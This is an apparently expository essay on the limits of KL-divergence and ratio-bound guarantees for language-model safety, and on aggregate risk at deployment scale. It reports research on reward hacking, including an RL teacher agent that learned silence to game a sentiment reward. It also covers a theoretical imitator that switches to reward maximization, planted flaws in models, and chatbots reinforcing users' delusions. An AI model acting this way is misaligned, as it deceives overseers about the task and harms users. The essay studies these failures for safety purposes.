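The usual KL penalty doesn't limit divergence, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists what can happen when optimization goes wrong: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

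### Averages over queries

A KL figure for a whole model is normally an average over many queries. Beirami and colleagues analyze the training problem one prompt at a time, but note that in practice developers can only solve it on average over a set of prompts. This average can hide large divergences on rare queries. If some class of queries makes up one millionth of traffic, the model's answers to them can diverge from the prior by 1,000 nats and add only 0.001 nats to the average. A divergence of 1,000 nats can turn an answer with a prior probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ into a certainty.

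If K is the average divergence and b the average base rate over all queries, the formula for KL budgets still limits p, which is also an average, but it no longer limits the elicitation probability for any particular query. In the example, the rare class could produce a bad answer every time and add only one in a million to p. The limit on p may be what matters for harm that users run into by accident, but it gives little protection against someone who can find out which queries belong to the rare class and send them on purpose.

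Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem as long as the service applies it to every query. The ratio bound then holds for each query separately, including untested ones.

### Guarantees between the two

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) compare the two kinds of guarantee while working on a different problem, how to limit the probability that a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. They compare the model with a "safe" model that was not trained on the work and so could reproduce it only by coincidence. If no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model, then copying is at most 2ᵏ times as likely too.

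A similar proof works for a KL budget only if the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average for nearly all outputs. Even then, the bound has an extra term δ, the probability that the logarithm strays from its average. In the worst case for a budget of 1 nat, the logarithm is close to zero for 95.7% of answers and 24.5 for the rest. The remaining 4.3% counts toward δ, so the guarantee excludes all of the disastrous answers.

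Ratio bounds limit how much a probability can grow, so they offer little protection when it was already high. Vyas and colleagues mention a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so any model satisfies the bound. They consider this reasonable, much as nobody blames a word processor for what people paste into it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) is more critical and proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The anchoring claim has the same weakness. If a user's message already makes a dangerous answer likely under the prior, then R · b may be close to one or above it, and the bound rules out little or nothing.

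Other measures of divergence lie between KL and the largest ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL penalties are too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward when the training data covers only some of the possible answers. They replace the KL penalty with one that includes the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of the ratio Q(x)/P(x) instead of the average of its logarithm. This changes only one line of a popular training method. They prove that, with this change, the amount of data a model needs to match a better model depends on how well the data covers the better model's answers, not on how well it covers every answer that training might lead to.

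They focus on the quality of typical answers, but the same divergence gives a much better limit on rare ones. If the average ratio is at most C, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives p ≤ √(C · b). The limits compared in the table are the same size on a logarithmic scale, since ln 2.72 ≈ 1.

| Quantity with a limit on it | Limit | Ceiling on p when b = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Average logarithm of the ratio (KL divergence) | 1 nat | 4.3% |
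| Average ratio (chi-squared divergence) | 2.72 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Largest ratio (ratio bound) | 2.72 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |

The Rényi divergences are a family of measures that connects the three rows. Each has an order, which can be any positive number. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio, and as the order increases the measure approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives limits for best-of-N sampling at every order. For N = 6, they rise from 0.96 at order 1 to 1.19 at order 2 and approach ln 6, about 1.79. Best-of-N sampling does well at every order, so its safety for rare outputs explains its small KL divergence, rather than the reverse.

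### An imitator that can't rule things out

All these guarantees compare the deployed model with the prior, but people trust the human behavior that the prior imitates. Cohen and colleagues argue that a model can be close to the prior without being close to human behavior.

Part of their argument can be shown with only two outcomes. If people never perform some act, and a model trained to predict them gives it a probability of 1%, the divergence of the humans from the model, D(human‖model), is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Pretraining reduces this quantity, which is already tiny. If the model is deployed unchanged, it has zero divergence from the prior but infinite divergence from the humans, because it sometimes does what they never do. Pretraining penalizes a model heavily for failing to predict what people write, but only lightly for giving a little probability to what they don't.

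Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that has predicted people well so far, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on acts to collect as much reward as possible. The second program is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good strategy. Since the event has never occurred, no past data can distinguish between the two programs. The imitator must therefore assign a probability of roughly 2^−Δ to people suddenly behaving like reward maximizers.

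A reinforcement learning agent with a KL budget can use that share by waiting for an unprecedented event and then switching to the reward-maximizing strategy. The switch adds about Δ bits of divergence in total over the rest of the agent's existence. That amount depends on how simple the event, the reward and the strategy are to describe. It doesn't depend on how well the humans behaved, or directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

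They point to self-driving cars as a practical parallel, because the cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They take the separate premise that maximizing reward would be harmful from earlier work on imperfect rewards.

The theorem undermines KL budgets much more than ratio bounds. If Δ is 100 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A lifetime KL budget of 70 nats is enough to allow the switch with certainty, while a lifetime ratio bound of 1,000 keeps its probability below 10⁻²⁷. But a ratio bound can't remove the problem, because the imitator gives some probability to a switch the humans would never have made. If Δ is only 20 bits, that probability is about one in a million.

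Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the prior. The agent earned more reward when an automated sentiment rater scored the student's replies as more positive. At first they used an ordinary KL penalty, but once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. They therefore built the agent so that its KL divergence from the prior could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

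With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. Once both sides had settled into this pattern, the prior gave silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing and partly succeeded. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching as better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, so a smaller divergence per token did not make the behavior more normal.

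A budget of 10 nats is enough to make any behavior certain if the prior would produce it once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from real teachers even though it was within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

Defenders of KL limits can object that ten nats is a large allowance. Best-of-N sampling would need about 60,000 samples per conversation before its own limit on KL divergence got that high. They can also point out that the harm was a rude and useless teacher, and that the experiment did not test the theory's claim that the strategies with the highest reward are simple ones. The paper acknowledges this gap and describes both its base model and its training as too weak to validate the theory directly. It also defends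 KL divergence against a popular alternative, total variation distance, which limits the amount of probability that can move. Total variation distance does worse even with a perfect imitation of a trusted person, because the agent can move all of the permitted probability onto whatever earns the most reward, including acts the person would never perform.

The proposed remedy is to change the prior. A pessimistic imitator keeps every explanation of human behavior that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three plausible explanations give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a human for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, which holds with high probability, the imitator is no more likely than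 the human to take any given action. A KL budget relative to the imitator is then also a KL budget relative to the human, and a model that stays within it has zero probability of doing something the human would never do.

The imitator asks for help less over time, in the sense that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, although they are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible.

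### Errors in the reward

The worst case for a KL budget occurs only if something pushes the model toward the bad output, and Kwa and colleagues study what might do so. They treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. Their result depends on the error's tail, or how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy tail, the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

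Suppose a pretrained model's answers have a reward above t with probability t⁻³, which is a heavy tail. Training can raise the average reward by about 10 if the model gives answers with a reward of 1,000 in 1% of cases, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the pretrained model. Answers with a reward of a million in one case out of 100,000 achieve the same gain with 0.0003 nats. The required divergence approaches zero as the answers become more extreme. If the probability of a reward above t is instead e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the gain requires about 10 nats however extreme the answers are. When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, even an enormous gain in reward can therefore leave a model no more useful than before training.

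If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, the best model under a weak enough penalty becomes as good as anyone likes. To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have required a divergence of about 13 nats from the anchor and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

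This evidence favors the defenders, with some reservations. The search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings. The errors are also probably not independent of the true value, and the reassuring theorem requires independence. The authors mention this as a possible reason why earlier experiments found that true quality declines under heavy optimization even though reward models appear to have light tails. They add that the harmful models in their proof are only some of those that score well, and that training might not find them. A reward with an upper limit can't have a heavy tail, and this includes the pass-or-fail rewards common in training on mathematics and code. Rewards tied to money are more worrying, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, and capping the reward would teach a trading agent to ignore very large gains and losses.

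A ratio bound limits how much of the average reward can come from extreme answers, which blocks an easy way to reach enormous reward. It doesn't make those answers useful. Kwa and colleagues show that selecting answers whose reward is above a high threshold, which is close to what a quantilizer does, doesn't improve true value when the reward errors are heavy-tailed enough.

### Anchoring to several models

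Later work aims for a ratio bound that doesn't require trusting any single prior. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that a service has several models and that s of them are safe, though nobody knows which. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and computes that answer's probability under every model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer.

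Suppose two of three models are safe and give a dangerous answer a probability of 10⁻¹², while the third gives it a probability of one half. The third model will often propose the answer, but the algorithm accepts only about six in a trillion of those proposals. Each round therefore returns the answer with a probability of 10⁻¹², and ten rounds return it with a probability of at most 10⁻¹¹. Over R rounds, the probability of any category of bad outputs is at most R times its average probability under the s safest models. This holds for every prompt, even if the other models are malicious and the harm can't be seen in the output, as with a message hidden in an image. With s set to 1, the algorithm relies on the lowest probability that any model gives an output, much like the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues, and it can run on existing models.

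The algorithm works best when the safe models give similar probabilities to the same answers. Otherwise it often gives no answer, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They expect it to be better at stopping a flaw planted in one model than jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models at once. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tracks rejections to identify unsafe models and exclude them from the vote. The paper claims that the operator can control the variant's risk threshold.

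Kalai and colleagues also state that their bounds apply to one prompt at a time. Even if each answer leaks very little information, the leaks can add up over repeated calls, and their definition of safety leaves out harm that arises from many interactions together.

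## From one query to billions: expected counts and whether harm adds up

Multiplying a bound for one query by the number of queries gives a bound for a whole service. If a service answers n queries in some period, and each has probability p of getting a particular kind of bad output, the expected count, or average number, of those outputs is n · p. If p is one in a billion, a service that answers a billion queries a day, fewer than ChatGPT handled in July 2025, produces an average of one such output a day and 365 a year.

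### Expected count and aggregate risk

The formula for the expected count needs very few assumptions. If each answer scores 1 when it is bad and 0 when it is not, the average score of one answer is p. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so n answers have an average total of n · p, even if one bad answer makes others more likely.

Aggregate risk, the probability that at least one bad output occurs in the period, takes more work. If the answers are independent, each one is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and all n are acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The aggregate risk is therefore

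1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

where the approximation is very accurate for small p. In the example, np is 1 for a single day, and the aggregate risk is 63%. About 37% of days pass without a bad output, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more.

The expected count and the aggregate risk are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. They correctly conclude that it would average one harmful output a day, but they also give 1 as the approximate value of the aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 63%. The expected count approximates the aggregate risk well only when it is far below one. The error doesn't affect their argument, because the same model's aggregate risk over a week is 99.9%.

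The table shows both quantities for a billion queries a day.

| Per-query probability p | Expected count in a year | Aggregate risk for a day | Aggregate risk for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 365,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 365 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.365 | 0.1% | 31% |
| 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0004 | 0.0001% | 0.04% |

An operator who wants the yearly chance of any such event to stay under 1% therefore needs a p of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 36 trillion, which is about 36,000 times stricter than one in a billion. The requirement tightens as the service grows. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by a third between February and September 2026, and if queries grew at the same rate, p would have had to fall by a quarter to keep the aggregate risk constant.

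Answers from one model are not independent, and when bad outputs come in clusters, the aggregate risk is usually lower than the formula gives for the same expected count. It is never higher than the expected count, np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. An expected count of 0.01 a year therefore means a yearly risk of at most 1%, however the answers depend on one another.

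### A ratio bound at a billion queries a day

Suppose the base rate b of some extreme output is 10⁻¹², and the service uses a quantilizer with q = 0.01, which makes no output more than 100 times as likely as under the prior. Then p is at most 10⁻¹⁰, and the service could produce up to 36.5 of these outputs a year on average. Sampling from the prior would produce an average of 0.365 a year, or about one every 2.7 years.

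The guarantee relative to the prior holds however many queries the service answers. The expected count is at most 100 times what the prior would have given, and so is the expected harm. A defender of anchoring can say that, if the prior imitates people well, the service's expected harm is at most 100 times that of a crowd of ordinary writers answering the same questions.

The assurance that nothing extreme will happen does not hold over a year, because even the untouched prior has a 31% chance of producing at least one of these outputs, and a quantilizer at its ceiling is almost certain to produce one. The quantilizer's aggregate risk is also at most 100 times the prior's, but that bound is uninformative here because 100 times 31% is more than 100%. To keep the yearly risk under 1% with this quantilizer, the base rate would have to be below 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁶.

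The 36.5 is a ceiling, and the service would reach it only if the scoring program ranked every one of these outputs in the top 1%. If the program ranked them all lower, the quantilizer would never produce them. A KL budget has a much higher ceiling. With the same base rate, a budget of 1 nat allows p to reach 4.3%, or 43 million of these outputs a day.

### How much a clean test can show

Developers could try to confirm by testing that p is small enough. Suppose a tester samples m independent answers and finds no failures. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ᵐ, so the tester can rule out every p that makes it less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/m, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

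Evaluations with thousands of examples, the scale Anthropic describes, are far too small for a large service. If none of 3,000 answers is bad, the upper bound on the rate of bad answers is one in a thousand. At a billion queries a day, that is compatible with a million bad answers daily.

Bringing the bound down to one in a billion takes three billion clean answers. That is only three days of traffic, but a person checking one answer every ten seconds would need about 950 years without a break. An automated judge is faster but has to be nearly perfect. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, it raises 3,000 false alarms, and someone has to examine each one before declaring the run clean. If it misses half the bad answers, the tester needs twice as many trials for the same bound.

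The model also has to be much better than the standard to have a fair chance of passing. If p is exactly one in a billion, the chance of three billion answers without a failure is only 5%, compared with 74% if p is a tenth of that.

For the 1% yearly target, the rule of three requires about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ clean answers, or 300 years of traffic. A busier service would collect those answers sooner but would need a proportionally lower p, so showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1% takes about 300 years of clean answers at any volume. Testers can estimate smaller probabilities with methods that make rare outputs more frequent or extrapolate from more common ones, but these methods require extra assumptions.

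### What software engineers found

Engineers who wrote programs for aircraft and power plants faced this problem long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that no available method could demonstrate extremely low failure rates in complex software.

They prefer a Bayesian calculation to the rule of three. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of

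t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for a further time t without failing. It is an even bet whether the program will last as long again as it has already lasted. To expect a billion hours before the next failure, in the sense of the median, the observer needs to have seen a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years on a single machine. For the service with a billion queries a day, a 99% chance of a clean year would require 99 clean years beforehand. This differs from the 300 years above because the calculation gives the probability of a clean year directly, without a separate confidence level, but nobody can wait that long either.

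An observer may have good reasons to trust the program before any test. Littlewood and Strigini work out how strong those reasons must be. If the goal is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasts only a thousand hours, the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the program meets the goal, and the test adds almost nothing to that belief.

The anchoring claim supplies a starting belief of this kind. Several thousand clean answers cannot show that p is below one in a billion, so anyone confident that it is must rely almost entirely on an argument about pretraining, including the claim that post-training changes the probabilities of rare outputs very little. Littlewood and Strigini would not object to that in principle, since they allow strong starting beliefs that have a scientific foundation.

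Even a perfect track record leaves a substantial chance of failure next time. If a method of building software has succeeded in all n earlier uses, and the observer again starts without an opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last ten models all met a strict standard would still have a one in twelve chance of missing it with the eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because a new product is rarely similar enough to the old ones.

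Repairing failures as they turn up has diminishing returns. In data from testing a command and control system, the mean time to failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are increasingly hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures. This caution applies at least as strongly to a language model, because retraining it to fix one answer changes weights that produce all the others.

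Developers can also stack safeguards. Two filters that each miss one bad answer in a thousand would together miss only one in a million if their mistakes were independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

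### The aviation standard

The best-known requirement of this kind comes from civil aviation, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ "catastrophic failure conditions" per hour of operation, excluding software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of this size prompted their original paper. Some were stricter. A safety-critical processor for urban trains, for example, had to fail less than once in 10¹² hours.

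Even a very low failure rate can add up to a substantial chance of failure if a system is used enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of one failure in a billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They find this reasonable because each aircraft carries many such systems. Their calculation implies about 100 million hours of operation in total. A service with a billion queries a day handles 100 million queries in 2.4 hours. To have the same 10% chance of a catastrophe in 30 years, its probability of catastrophe per query would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴.

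The comparison is fair only for outputs as harmful as the loss of an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini derive the requirement for a computer from what its failure would do to the plant or vehicle around it. Most bad answers from a chatbot cause no comparable damage, so outputs like rude jokes don't need a one-in-100-trillion standard.

Regulators have also accepted systems whose reliability they could not prove. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, admitting that his agency could not establish some things about the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level". Engineers use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, even though it contains a warning, noted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

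Complex software can turn out to be very reliable even when nobody has proven that it will be. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but they add that this was the record before the large outage of January 15, 1990.

### The case for looking at harm per use

A large expected count is not by itself a reason to worry. If each query brings a benefit worth v on average, and a bad output costs c, a service that answers n queries has an expected net value of

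n · (v − p · c)

The number of queries multiplies the benefit and the harm equally, so if the expression in brackets is positive, the service does more good than harm whether it has one user or a billion. A headline that a chatbot gives 365 dangerous answers a year leaves out the 365 billion queries it answered. At that rate, someone who asked it ten questions a day for 50 years would have about a 1 in 5,500 chance of ever receiving a dangerous answer.

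People also fail at the tasks they hand over to models, so the relevant quantity is the difference between p and the human failure rate, h. Suppose human advisers give a dangerously wrong answer once in 100,000 times and a model does so once in a million. At a billion answers a day, the model would make 1,000 such mistakes instead of the advisers' 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients, partly because it could operate where they can't. If a regulator required such a robot to fail no more than once in a billion, patients would be denied the safer option.

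Most bad outputs also cause no harm. A user may recognize the answer as nonsense, ask a friend, lose interest or lack the means to act on it. If only one dangerous answer in 10,000 leads to an injury, a service that gives one such answer a day causes an injury about once every 27 years. When harm does occur, the company can correct the model, a court can award damages and other users can learn from the case.

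This reply is strong and seems right for most chatbot errors. A wrong date, a poor recipe or an insulting remark does little harm each time, and the total harm is just the sum of these small harms. The number of such errors matters only relative to the number of good answers and what people would have done otherwise.

Comparing the model with human advisers assumes that it replaces human advice, but many people ask a chatbot questions they would never have asked anyone. For those queries the alternative is no answer, which may be better or worse than the model's. The comparison also assumes that human and machine errors are equally serious. If human advisers cause $10,000 of damage once in 100,000 answers, the expected damage is 10 cents an answer. For a model that causes the same damage once in a million answers, it is 1 cent. But if each of the model's answers also has a one-in-a-trillion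 chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, that adds $1 an answer. The model's expected damage is then about ten times that of the human advisers, even though it makes far fewer mistakes.

### When one event outweighs all the others

The formula for net value uses the average cost of a bad output, c, so defenders can justify using it only if they know that average. It is fairly easy to estimate when costs are bounded. If no bad output can do more than $1,000 of damage, a few hundred incidents give a fair idea of the average, and later incidents won't change it much.

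When costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore, a service's past losses can be misleading for centuries. Suppose that 999,999 out of every million bad outputs cost $100 each and the remaining one costs a trillion dollars. The true average is about a million dollars. A service that produces one bad output a day has only about a 0.4% chance of producing the trillion-dollar one in ten years. After a decade, its recorded average will almost certainly be $100, which is 10,000 times too low, so the harm per use will look small when it isn't. If the service grows to 1,000 bad outputs a day, the trillion-dollar loss comes about once every 2.7 years.

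In more extreme cases, the harm per use rises with volume. Suppose the probability that a bad output causes a loss greater than t is 1/√t, with t measured in units of the smallest possible loss. The largest loss among N bad outputs then typically grows with the square of N. With ten times as many bad outputs, the largest loss is about 100 times as big. That single loss makes up much of the total, so the loss per output rises about tenfold. Real losses have some upper limit, so this growth stops when the largest loss reaches it.

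Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how quickly bad outputs become rarer as they become more harmful. If outputs that are ten times as harmful are 100 times as rare, each tenfold step in severity adds a tenth as much expected harm as the one before, and common, minor failures account for most of the total. If they are only five times as rare, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and nearly all the expected harm comes from events that have probably never happened.

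Defenders have reasons to expect the first pattern. An answer is only text, and it usually can't do great damage unless a capable person acts on it or other software carries it out, and nobody intervenes. Pretraining data also contains far more petty malice than detailed plans for mass murder. But the harm people do is not reliably bounded, since the two world wars account for a large share of all deaths in twentieth-century wars. A faithful imitation of people would inherit some of that pattern once it could act on the same scale.

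The quantilizer's limit of 100 times the prior's expected cost also applies to heavy-tailed costs. But if most of the prior's expected cost comes from an event that nobody has observed, nobody can tell whether 100 times that cost is acceptable.

The formula also fails for irreversible harm, because adding up benefits and harms over n queries assumes that the service continues after each failure and makes up for the loss. Society can recover from a bad investment tip, but it can't recall a working method for making a pathogen once people have copied it, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to benefit from later answers. Here the aggregate risk matters more than the expected count, since it makes little difference whether an unrecoverable disaster happens once or five times. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of getting through a century without such a disaster is only 37%.

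Learning from failures doesn't help in such cases either, because the first failure already does the harm we would want to prevent. Anthropic similarly argues that evaluations' failure to reveal rare behavior matters most "if one single failure could be catastrophic".

### Mental-health emergencies among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress. Its estimates show how quickly small shares become large counts and how easy it is to misread those counts. The percentages come from an initial analysis, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially.

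| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

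The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the shares to about 800 million weekly users. That gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once.

OpenAI does not seem to have published newer shares. Its May update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports better results on difficult test conversations but doesn't estimate how common such conversations are. Meanwhile, the number of users has kept growing, and OpenAI announced at the end of September that it had reached 1.2 billion a week. With that many users, the old shares would give 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.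 This assumes that people who have joined since 2025 are in distress as often as earlier users, which nobody outside the company can check.

These shares describe users, not model failures. Someone in a crisis may receive an excellent reply from ChatGPT, and their distress may have nothing to do with the software. OpenAI estimated how often a certain kind of query arrives. To get the per-query probability p, we would multiply that frequency by the probability that the model answers such a query badly. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the 0.05% share for suicidal thoughts or intent comes to 1.25 million messages. If, for illustration, one in a thousand replies to these messages were harmful, there would be 1,250 harmful replies a day, and p would be one in two million.

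OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% in real traffic, but it didn't give the rate before or after, so the expected number of such replies can't be calculated from this estimate. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's replies met the guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

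Even the counts of users are unreliable, because rare conditions are hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that is 99% accurate would flag 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also 9,999 who are healthy.

The count depends as much on the definition as on the detector. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarizes a study by McBain and colleagues of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They classified 0.21% of the conversations as being about mental health when they counted only real people seeking help for a psychological problem. Including any conversation with mental-health content raised the share to 4.90%, about 23 times as high, in the same set of conversations.

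Independent testing gives a better view of how models respond. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model. The older GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models encouraged or facilitated suicide.

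Multiplying these percentages by OpenAI's shares would give a meaningless number, because Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users to be difficult edge cases. But a tiny p averaged over recipes and homework questions doesn't measure the risk to someone in the middle of a manic episode. Anchoring offers little protection here, because a reply that warmly agrees with a deluded person can be ordinary text.

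Some of the suspected harm is irreversible. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays an October 2026 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting in the previous year to long ChatGPT conversations. The article notes that these links don't establish that the chatbot caused any of the deaths. Among hundreds of millions of users, many people would kill themselves each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to one beforehand. Reported cases also leave out deaths that nobody connected with a chatbot and people whom a good reply may have saved. Estimating the net effect would require comparing distressed users with similar people who had no chatbot to talk to, and neither OpenAI's percentages nor Transluce's simulations make that comparison.

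## How rare the rare outputs are: measurements and forecasts

Researchers who study rare misbehavior usually measure the elicitation probability of individual queries, because the per-query probability p is an average that may come almost entirely from a small fraction of queries. Suppose that nearly all queries to a service have an elicitation probability of one in a billion, but one query in a million is dangerous, with an elicitation probability of one half. Then p is about one in two million. At a billion queries a day, the 1,000 dangerous queries would lead to about 500 bad outputs, and all the others together to about one.

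A developer who tests 1,000 typical queries has a 99.9% chance of including none of the dangerous kind. Even if they measured every elicitation probability in the test perfectly, they would then estimate p at one in a billion, 500 times too low. Drawing more answers to the same queries wouldn't help. The developer needs either far more queries or a way to estimate, from 1,000 of them, the highest elicitation probability among a billion.

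### Three measures of risk

Erik Jones and other researchers at Anthropic worked on that inference in 2025. They define three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk now has to allow for differences between queries. If their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each query once, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

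The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behavior, as the researchers saw in their own data. For example, if 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the worst-query risk is 0.1% and no query exceeds the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Someone could therefore get harmful information from such a model by sending enough ordinary queries.

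### Extending a line from a small test

The forecast depends on a pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. It takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Keep the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
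3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share against the score.
4. To forecast a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line reaches a share of 1/n, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). The result is the forecast of the worst-query risk.

The double logarithm spreads the probabilities between zero and one over the whole number line, so a forecast cannot exceed 100%. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as floods and record temperatures. The largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three distributions, whatever the original data looked like. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers give reasons to expect a Gumbel distribution here, but it remains an assumption.

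Suppose the line passes through an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% of queries and 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1% in a test of 1,000 queries. The table extends this line.

| Share of queries at or above this level | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
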